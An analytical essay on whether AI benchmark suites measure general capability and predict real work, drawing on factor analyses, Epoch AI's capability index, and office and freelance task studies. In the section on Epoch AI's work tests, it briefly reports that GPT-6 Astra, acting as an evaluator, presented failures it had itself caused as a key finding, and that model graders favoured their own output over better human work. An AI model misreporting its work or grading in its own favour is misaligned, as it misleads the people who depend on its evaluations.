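Systems that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, which is the best evidence that the leader of a suite will also do well on other tasks. Epoch AI compared models' rankings on pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. If a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding this well, it may also predict its rank on tests that nobody has run.

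A common factor could explain models' scores across benchmarks. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed such a factor for human mental test scores in 1904, after noticing that people who did well on one test tended to do well on others.

### Correlations, components and factors

Suppose a tester runs a large number of models on three benchmarks. A correlation matrix lists the correlation between each pair.

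| | Reading | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Coding | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 |

In a model with one factor, a system's score depends on its factor value, the benchmark's loading and a remainder. If the remainders are uncorrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so we can work out the loadings from the correlation matrix. The squared loading for reading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for mathematics and 0.7 for coding.

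The squared loading is also the share of a benchmark's variance that comes from the factor. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average. The rest, which *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the benchmark's uniqueness, includes noise and any skill that only this benchmark tests.

Many studies use principal component analysis instead. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their total variance as possible. In this example it captures 76%, more than the factor's 65%, because it also includes some of the variance specific to each benchmark. The share also tends to be larger in suites with fewer benchmarks. If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the first component captures 67% of the variance with three benchmarks but 52% with 30.

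To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis. They generate random tables of the same size as the real one and keep only the components that are larger than those in the random tables. If several factors remain, the data don't determine what each one represents, because rotating the factors leaves the fit unchanged, just as a position on a map can be described using north and east or north-east and south-east. Factor names such as "reasoning" are therefore the researchers' interpretation.

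### What the studies found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 HELM tasks and found three factors, which it interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Scores on tasks that measured how well a model predicts text depended almost entirely on the language-modelling factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) instead found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance in 12 tests, along with a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. In people, a general factor usually explains 40% to 50%. The study removed near-copies from a set of 3,862 models, leaving 591, but looser rules that kept 1,599 or 2,415 models gave very similar results.

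In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compressed benchmark scores into a few principal components and used these to predict performance on other tasks. Kearns later applied their method to 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, leaving out one task at a time. The first component explained at least 73% of the variance whichever task was left out.

Most of the later studies also found one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one behind ten popular benchmarks, all with loadings above 0.76. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found one behind a set of cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used more varied material, including computer use, video and games. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on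 133 benchmarks, which filled 23% of the table. They calculated the variance shares only from smaller tables without gaps.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Method | Variance explained by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
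| Kearns | 4,395 | 18 at a time | Principal components | 73% or more |
| Zhang and colleagues (equal fine-tuning study) | 61 | 24 | Principal components | 70% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | Principal components | About 50% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | Principal components | 78% to 90% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |
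| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | Principal components | 95% |

The shares of 90% or more all come from narrow sets of tasks or small tables. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had 42 models with scores on the same four benchmarks, but only six with scores on the same 13. Six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so a few components are bound to explain most of the variance. Epoch AI's share of about half is probably a better guide to a broad suite, and is still far more than one component would explain if the benchmarks were unrelated.

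Predicting missing scores is a harder test than explaining variance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. Two factors worked best, with a median error of 4.6 points, and adding more made the predictions worse. They also predicted the scores of 27 new models using only older models' results and five scores from each new model, and the median error rose to 4.8 points. This is strong evidence that benchmark results overlap. But many leading models are less than 4.6 points apart, so these predictions often can't show which of them is ahead.

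### A dimension beyond general capability

In Epoch AI's analysis, the first component gave similar positive weights to benchmarks as different as science questions, coding and games. A second component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Models that scored high on it did well at multi-step computer tasks but badly at vision and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI called this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

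Epoch AI proposes two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes the second component as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

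Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found a second factor that separated kinds of task, but theirs had coding and long documents at one end and web research and competition mathematics at the other. The studies therefore agree much more about the large factor than about what remains after removing it.

Whether win rates show general capability depends on which of the two worlds we are in. The model that leads a suite should also do well on unfamiliar tasks in a deep world, but in a contingent world it should do well only on tasks that its developer has worked on and similar ones.

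### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The predicted score, as a fraction, is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The formula resembles the Bradley–Terry model, with a benchmark in place of one opponent.

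This makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they took. Suppose three models were each tested on an easy benchmark, a hard one or both, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | Not tested |
| Y | Not tested | 27% |
| Z | 88% | 50% |

If we set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0, Z's score of 88% gives it a capability of about 2. Z scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also about 2. X's 73% on the easy benchmark gives it a capability of about 1. Y's 27% on the hard benchmark puts its capability about 1 below that benchmark's difficulty, so Y's capability is also about 1. According to the formula, X and Y are equally capable, although their scores differ by 46 points.

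With real data, the slopes are also unknown, and the scores never fit exactly. Ho and colleagues estimated all the values together by minimizing the squared errors, with a slight penalty for extreme values. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with fewer than four scores. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so they fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, according to Epoch AI.

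A win rate couldn't compare X and Y directly, and it gives easy and hard benchmarks equal weight. Suppose two models have capabilities of 4 and 5, and the slopes are again 1. They should score 98.2% and 99.3% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0, and 38% and 62% on one with a difficulty of 4.5. If noise reversed their order on the easy benchmark, the weaker model would gain a full win, but its estimated capability would hardly change.

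The index still shares some weaknesses with a win rate. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count roughly twice, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. New results can also change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, and therefore the estimated capabilities of models whose scores stayed the same. In principle, adding a model could therefore reverse the order of two others, although Epoch AI describes such shifts as slight.

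Ho and colleagues checked the formula with ten-fold cross-validation, which means fitting it to nine-tenths of the scores, predicting the remaining tenth, and repeating this until every score has been predicted. They report an R² of 0.86, where 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Part of this accuracy reflects how hard each benchmark is rather than how capable the models are. Within single benchmarks that had more than 25 scores, the average R² was 0.71, and that figure was calculated on scores already used to fit the formula.

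The errors also followed a pattern across model families. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests recognising places from images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, partly because a model's ability can differ quite a lot between these areas. Someone choosing a model for coding has little reason to prefer the general score to the software engineering index.

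### Model size and training compute

The factor may reflect only a model's size or the computation used to train it, rather than general capability. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters had higher factor values, although the benefit diminished as size increased. In the equal fine-tuning study by Zhang and colleagues, the first component rose with pretraining computation.

When Kearns accounted for model size, the average correlation between the 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the pattern but not most of it. Size accounted for only about 47% of the variation in models' values on the dominant factor.

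Two large factors replaced the dominant one in Kearns's preferred model, which let size influence several abilities. But much the same happened when Kearns converted the scores to a logistic scale and left size out, so the split doesn't show that the original factor was only a stand-in for size. The preferred model's advantage in predicting tasks left out of the fitting was not statistically significant.

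Training compute doesn't fully determine capability. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability was falling about sixfold each year, although their estimates ranged from no change to a fiftyfold reduction.

A more basic reply is that size may be a cause of general capability rather than a rival explanation for it. Similarly, violinists with more years of practice tend to play most pieces better because practice has improved their general skill. The objection is stronger against the idea of a single underlying ability, since twenty separate abilities that all improved with size would also produce a large common factor. That factor would still predict performance on a new task if the ability that task requires also improves with size.

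### Benchmarks that resemble one another

The correlations may also be high because researchers keep choosing similar tests. The cybersecurity study is an extreme case. Its first component explained 95% of the variance, but doing well on all 23 tasks would show only that a model is good at cybersecurity. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its single factor partly as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

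Correlations are nearly as high between different kinds of benchmark as within one kind. In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation was 0.68 between different kinds and 0.79 within the same kind. If the common factor came only from repeated tests of the same skill, the correlation between different kinds should be much lower.

But Epoch AI's categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and most of the benchmarks used problems whose answers a program can check. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably favours mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks are far from covering all economically useful tasks. A high correlation between mathematics and coding scores is weak evidence about how well a model would run a six-month project with an unclear goal.

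Scores on some pairs of tests are also weakly correlated. Kearns found a correlation of 0.11 between a task on judging statements about sport and a logic puzzle about who is lying. Correlations between individual benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, even though each of those benchmarks contributes to the index.

A better test would be to check whether a benchmark that measures something unusual correlates with the rest. Epoch AI suggests this but points out that outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data.

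### Why correlations shrink among the leaders

A correlation across hundreds of models can be high even if the benchmarks disagree about the best ones. Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a system's general ability and a specific part that is unrelated from one benchmark to the next. If the standard deviations of these parts are *A* and *S*, the correlation between two benchmarks is

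correlation = *A*² / (*A*² + *S*²)

If the specific part has a standard deviation of 5 points in every group of systems, and both parts are normally distributed, the results are as follows.

| Group of systems | Standard deviation of general ability | Correlation between two benchmarks | Pairs of systems that both benchmarks put in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems, weak to strong | 15 points | 0.90 | 86% |
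| Strong systems | 5 points | 0.50 | 67% |
| Leaders | 3 points | 0.26 | 59% |
| Closely matched leaders | 1 point | 0.04 | 51% |

The benchmarks are equally good in every row. The correlation falls only because the systems become more alike in general ability while their specific strengths and weaknesses vary as much as before. Among closely matched top systems, the ranking on one benchmark barely predicts the ranking on another.

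Real data show signs of this. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with results from many years tend to have higher correlations. METR's measure of how long a task an AI system can complete, for example, has results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI adds in a newsletter that current models differ on some of the highly correlated benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models in 2025 were within about 0.2 capability units of one another. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, their predicted scores would differ by at most 5 points, which is half the formula's typical error.

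*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 on. The paper suggests that models were becoming more specialised. Four models are too few to show this, and the paper treats the result as provisional.

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a clearer example. The researchers tested six base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions. To get them to act as agents, the researchers gave them the opening of another model's work on a task to continue. Each model made eight attempts at every task in SWE-bench Verified with each of two harnesses.

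| Base model | Tasks solved with SWE-agent | Tasks solved with OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 33.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.1% | 4.7% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.89. The top two models swapped places, as did the bottom two, but no model moved between the top, middle and bottom of the table. MiMo-V2.5 and Qwen3.5-35B were also strong on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on a test of web research, although their order again varied. Qin and colleagues conclude that broad tiers persist across settings while exact ranks depend on the harness and the kind of task. Six models are a small sample, and the gaps between the models that swapped places may be noise, but we would expect this pattern from range restriction.

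Using more benchmarks partly solves the problem. In the invented example, suppose the leaders' general ability has a standard deviation of 3 points. If a tester picks two leaders at random, the one that scores higher on a single benchmark has the greater general ability about 67% of the time. Averaging 25 benchmarks raises this to about 90%, because specific strengths and weaknesses tend to cancel out, though they would not if all 25 benchmarks tested coding.

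A broad suite can identify which of two leading systems is more capable in general, but it can still often be wrong about which is better for a particular job. The system with the higher average over 25 benchmarks would beat the other on a new benchmark only about 66% of the time, because specific strengths matter as much there as on any other benchmark.

### Tuning for many benchmarks at once

The remaining objection is that some developers prepare their models more thoroughly than others for the same well-known benchmarks. That alone could produce a common factor, even if the preparation doesn't help on other tasks.

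When Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same fine-tuning, the first component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and among Qwen models alone it reached 93%. The share should have fallen if unequal preparation were the main cause of the common factor. Unequal preparation had apparently made the common factor look weaker than it was.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text from Wikipedia, arXiv and Stack Exchange that was written after the models' release. This requires no skill at answering test questions. The base models' ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed closely with their benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average Kendall's τ of 0.78). However, the models had at most 14 billion parameters and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, so the results may not apply to the largest models or to long agentic tasks.

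Ho and colleagues looked for the effect of tuning in a different way, by comparing capabilities estimated from benchmarks that leading developers had reported with those estimated from benchmarks that no leading developer had. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 9 benchmarks in one group and 10 in the other, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune for benchmarks more aggressively than others do, which would make their models look closer to the leading models than they are.

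Tuning therefore doesn't explain away the common factor, at least among small models. It is harder to tell how much of the recent progress on agentic tasks is general. Qin and colleagues tracked one of their own models through pretraining. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 10% to 27% during the stage that introduced records of agents' work and longer documents. At some stages, its agentic performance changed noticeably while its scores on conventional tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code barely moved. Developers can evidently improve one kind of ability without much change in the others, and a model improved in this way could rise in the rankings of a suite made up mostly of agentic benchmarks without becoming much more capable outside it.

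## How well suite results predict work outside the suite

Agreement between two benchmarks is only indirect evidence of how well a system will do a job. A more direct check is to give systems work from outside any suite and see whether those that lead on suites do it best. This tests external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions that produced it.

Suite results can be used to predict three things about work outside the suite: how well a system will do it, whether it will do better than another system, and by how much. Some of these predictions can hold while others fail. Suppose systems A and B score 80% and 70% on a suite, but a firm can use only 40% of A's work and 38% of B's. The scores ranked the systems correctly, but they overstated how good both would be and made A's lead look five times as large as it was.

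A win rate predicts only how systems will rank against each other. A correlation between suite scores and results at work has a similar limit, because it can be perfect even if every system does the work too badly to be useful.

### Epoch AI's own work as a test

In autumn 2026, Epoch AI tested whether leading models could do its employees' work. In the October round (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

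In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI judged AI models' output by the requirements it sets for human employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

The November round included two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 and Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's index, but in this hand-graded test Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings.

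Hong and colleagues point out that models may be meeting the easier requirements. A score of 65% does not mean that a model finished 65% of the tasks or is 65% of the way to doing the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An employee who did this might have met most of the requirements and still produced a worthless result.

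Small improvements can also matter a great deal near the top of the scale. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 65%, the model would meet all ten about 1% of the time. An 82% chance would raise this to 14%, and a 98% chance would raise it to 82%. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows why one model could lead by 17 points even though neither completed a single task. How much better one model is than the other therefore depends on whether partly correct work has any value to the person who asked for it.

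### What so few tasks can show

If the 11 tasks from October were a random sample of Epoch AI's work, a model that failed all of them could still, at 95% confidence, be capable of up to 24% of such work. But the sample was not random, because Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task. They removed it because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing the task makes sense in a test meant to track what models still cannot do, but it makes the models look worse than a full list of Epoch AI's tasks would.

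The 17-point gap in November is also less certain than it looks. Over 11 tasks, an average gap of that size is statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the gaps on individual tasks is less than about 25 points. A single task on which one model scored 90% and the other scored 0% would account for 8 of the 17 points. With one attempt per task, bad luck could produce such a result.

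The failures are stronger evidence than the ranking because they occurred across different kinds of work and the examples show recognisable errors of judgement. Still, all the work came from one research organisation that writes about AI, so a law firm or a hospital might get different results.

The gap between test scores and finished jobs was much wider for paid freelance work. A reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' post cites figures from the Remote Labor Index, a collection of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. GPT-5 automated 1.7%, although it averaged 58% on the ability ratings that Fourati used. The most common fault was work below a professional standard, found in 45.6% of the failures. These figures are too old to describe current agents, but they show that a model with a score of 58% may complete far fewer than 58% of jobs.

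### Whether the better-ranked model does better work

Epoch AI's index and its work tasks ranked the leading models differently in both rounds. In October, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 169 to 166 on the index, but the two tied on the work tasks. After a change in the index's statistical method, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is the more capable of the two.

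Even with that probability, the two models could perform equally well at work, because they are strong in different areas. In an earlier calculation of the index, used in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra led 166 to 164 overall but trailed 164 to 167 on software engineering.

Another test of professional work put the newer pair in the opposite order from Epoch AI's. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a benchmark from the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm worked with 14 specialised data suppliers to make the benchmark's 206 tasks, which cover 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. Kan and colleagues chose the fields where they expect the best models to matter most, and left out industries such as government and property.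 They criticise other broad benchmarks for choosing fields by their share of the economy.

Mercor builds its benchmarks with professionals. The APEX-Agents test in its *APEX Benchmarks* consists of tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that would take a person several hours.

| Models compared | Epoch AI's index | Test of work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | 169 to 166 | Epoch AI's tasks, October | Tied at 65% |
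| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | Roughly tied | Epoch AI's tasks, November | Fable 5.2 ahead by 17 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | Roughly tied | GDPx | GPT-6.2 Astra ahead |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 | 169 to 166 | APEX-Agents | Opus 5.5 ahead, 73.5% to 68.6% |

The index looks better when judged against both results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 than against Epoch AI's test alone. If one set of professional tasks favours Fable 5.2 and another favours GPT-6.2 Astra, a rough tie is a reasonable summary of their general capability, though it doesn't help anyone choose between them for a particular job.

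Scores for a single field can predict work outside the suite better than an overall score. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra was bad at software engineering despite its overall lead. This fits the weakness that Lee had found in GPT-6 Astra from benchmarks alone. However, this is only one case, and the two findings concern different versions of the model.

On APEX-Agents, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 finished in the order that the index predicts, but each score has a margin of error of 4.9 points, so their gap could be noise. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 67.8%, less than a point behind Fable 5.1. That is surprisingly close, because Gemini 3.7 Flash probably trails Fable 5.1 by at least 9 points on the index, a larger gap than the one between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. This estimate assumes that Gemini 3.7 Flash has no more index points than the later Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had 157, 9 fewer than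 Fable 5.1.

The index is better at separating broad tiers of models. In Epoch AI's October round, open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, did poorly even on the well-defined tasks where the leading closed models did best. Benchmarks had shown a similar gap. For example, Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, while the best closed models scored 171.

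The index has also predicted the size of differences with some success. When Epoch AI launched it, a 5-point gain roughly doubled the length of task a model could be expected to complete, as METR measures it. If that relationship still held, a model with a 3-point lead would complete tasks about 1.5 times as long. But METR's measure also comes from test tasks, so this is evidence that the index predicts another test measurement, not that it predicts the value of finished work.

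### An office test that disagreed with a headline index

Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, compared a larger group of models. Roig works at Kamiwaza AI, which wants its test, the Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI), to become a standard for businesses choosing models. The company therefore has an interest in showing that existing rankings serve businesses badly. KAMI is also a synthetic test, not a record of paid work, but its tasks resemble office chores: finding words in a long document, extracting figures from spreadsheet files and querying a customer database.

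KAMI has 19 question templates. A program generates 30 versions of each, with different values and often different files. Most models completed the whole set eight times, for 4,560 attempts each. Roig compared the results with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time combined ten benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and coding.

| Model | Headline index | Rank of 24 | KAMI | Rank of 24 |
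|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B Instruct 2507 | 45 | 1 | 88.2% | 1 |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 39 | 2 | 67.6% | 11 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507 | 30 | Tied for 7 | 59.9% | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | Tied for 18 | 73.4% | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20 (estimate) | 23 | 75.8% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 24 | 10.5% | 24 |

The index correctly picked the best and worst models but badly underrated two others, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B. Roig's conclusion that it fails as a useful gauge of performance on routine office tasks goes too far. The rank correlation between the index and KAMI, calculated from Roig's figures for all 24 models, is a moderate 0.56, and it rises to 0.86 without those two. Excluding them after seeing the results doesn't vindicate the index, and a buyer who followed it would have missed two of the four best models. But the higher correlation does show that most of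 the disagreement comes from a few large errors rather than a ranking that is wrong throughout. The index score for Claude 3.5 Haiku was also only an estimate.

Combining benchmarks made the suite much better at predicting KAMI rankings. Across the 18 models with scores on all three measures, the full ten-benchmark index had a rank correlation of 0.58 with KAMI, compared with only 0.06 for τ²-Bench Telecom, one of the ten. τ²-Bench Telecom tests how well agents use tools, which sounds closer to office work than competition mathematics does. Someone who relied on it alone because it seemed most relevant would have predicted KAMI rankings little better than chance.

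Roig's sharpest example of a misleading improvement compares two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the small Qwen3 4B scored 73.8% and the much larger, older Qwen2.5 72B scored 18.9%. On KAMI, Qwen2.5 72B scored 71.1% and Qwen3 4B scored 50.5%, even with its reasoning mode on. Tuning for benchmarks might explain part of this reversal, but the small model may really be better at mathematics, which helps little with copying the right figures out of a spreadsheet.

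An overall KAMI score can mislead a buyer. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3 14B correctly answered all 240 versions of one database question but only one of 720 questions on spreadsheet files. Llama 4 Maverick got 55% of the database questions and 54% of the spreadsheet questions right. Which model is better for a firm depends almost entirely on which of these tasks the firm needs done.

The study tested models from 2024 and 2025, and 16 of the 24 in the comparison were Qwen models. It is therefore weak evidence about how well indices predict the performance of the leading models of late 2026.

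### Unclear goals and standards that programs miss

Suites favour tasks whose answers a program can check. Such tasks usually have a clear goal, which much paid work lacks. At Epoch AI, the leading models did best at coding and data analysis, and worst when they had to decide what would make an informative experiment or infer a style from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of the organisation's graphics but produced a chart too crowded to communicate its point, whereas an Epoch AI designer made a simple one. A program that checked only whether the numbers were right could have given both charts the same mark.

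A broader suite could include this kind of work, since Epoch AI's tasks are in effect a small suite of it. But grading the work is expensive, which limits the number of tasks and makes the results noisier. Model graders would be cheaper, though Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

Adding open-ended tasks would not by itself show how close a model is to replacing an employee. Hong and colleagues note that designers often calibrate benchmarks to separate new models from old ones, not to compare models with people. A score can then rise from 20% to 80% without the model's work meeting a standard that an employer would accept. Designers can fix this by setting a pass mark in advance, based on work that someone has paid for.

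### Long tasks

Long tasks can magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, any one mistake ruins it, and the steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish the job 37% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time would finish it 61% of the time. A benchmark made up of single steps would show a gap of only half a percentage point between the two models.

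Real agents can notice and correct their mistakes, so the decline may not be this steep. Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on APEX-Agents, whose tasks take people several hours, which shows that length alone does not make current models fail. A suite can include more tasks of this length, but a six-month project would be hard to include because developers would probably have replaced the model before the result came in.

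### The software and instructions around a model

Firms deploy models with instructions, tools and a harness, and KAMI shows how much these can matter. On one database question, models averaged 19.6 correct answers out of 30. Roig then told them to inspect the database's structure first and gave one column a clearer name, and the average rose to 29.3. Qwen3 4B went from an average of 1 to 26. On this task, these changes removed most of the differences between models.

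The same changes, with one further hint, had a different effect on a harder question that asked for six facts from the database. The average score rose slightly, from 5.8 to 7.3 out of 30, but the best model's score fell.

| Model | Success without hints | Success with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B Instruct 2507, first test | 71.7% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct 2507, second test | 67.9% | 58.8% |
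| Original Qwen3 235B | 45.8% | 55.0% |

The hints made the leading model more likely to capitalise words that the database stored in lower case, and the model also stopped sampling the data to check its assumptions. Its lead over the original version shrank from at least 22 points to at most 4. An evaluator's conclusion about the value of upgrading would have depended heavily on which set of instructions they tested.

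Even the wording of a tool's output can affect the results. When a program ran correctly but printed nothing, KAMI's tool returned the message that the code had "executed successfully with no output". Some models treated this as a failure, stopped using the tool and tried to count words in a long file themselves, which never worked. On that question, the much smaller Llama 4 Scout scored 80.0%, compared with 57.9% for the overall leader.

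A broader suite could test each model with several harnesses and sets of instructions and report how much the ranking changes. Buyers could then see when a model's lead depends on the setup, but no public suite can include every firm's databases, tools and internal rules.

### Cost, and a test on the buyer's own work

Price can matter more than accuracy when the leading models do a task about equally well. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested 17 models on 21 programming tasks in Rails, a framework for building websites, with three attempts at each task. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, and Claude Fable 5 in 57. The 63 runs cost $75 with Fable 5.1, $120 with Opus 5 and $146 with Fable 5. A gap of one run is no evidence of a difference in accuracy, but Fable 5 cost almost twice as much as Fable 5.1. A suite can easily report cost alongside accuracy, though a firm's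 own bill will depend on how long its tasks are.

For a firm with a particular use in mind, Roig recommends a test in two stages. The firm first gives every candidate 60 attempts at each kind of task, drops the weak ones, and then gives the best two or three another 180. If a model succeeds about 70% of the time, the standard error is about 6 points after 60 attempts and 3 points after 240. The first stage can rule out a model that is much worse than the rest, but even after the second, a gap between two finalists on one kind of task is statistically significant only if it is at least about 8 points. A suite's ranking is still useful for choosing models for the first stage, provided the firm goes far enough down the ranking to include a few that the suite may have underrated.

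## What held-out and changing tests repair

A firm's own tasks make a good test partly because no developer has trained a model on them. Public rankings can gain the same advantage. In a held-out test, the testers keep the items from the developers whose systems they measure. In a dynamic benchmark, they replace items or add new ones over time. Both methods support the premise that scores come from ability rather than fit to the tests, but they do much less to support the premise that ability carries over to other kinds of work.

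### Private test sets

Machine learning depends on one simple trick, according to Hardt (2025) in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Researchers split their data in two, do whatever they like with the training part, and rank models on the rest. This works only if the test data doesn't influence the models, which depends on who holds that data and where the models run.

The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have several levels of secrecy. Some are public, and another 120 are "semi-private", meaning they are unpublished. But *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the contest built around the puzzles, warns that the semi-private ones carry some risk of leaking because testers have sent them to commercial models. Leading models usually run only on their developers' servers, so testing them requires sending the questions there.

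The contest's private tasks avoid this problem. Entrants hand over their whole system, which runs without internet access on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such system, built on a compressed open-weight model, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard using four graphics processors for 12 hours. On the private tasks, the winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

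Leaked items probably don't explain that rise, though entrants had another year to learn what these puzzles are like. But the same rules exclude the leading closed models, whose developers don't hand over their weights. The most secure version of the test therefore can't rank the systems most people want to compare.

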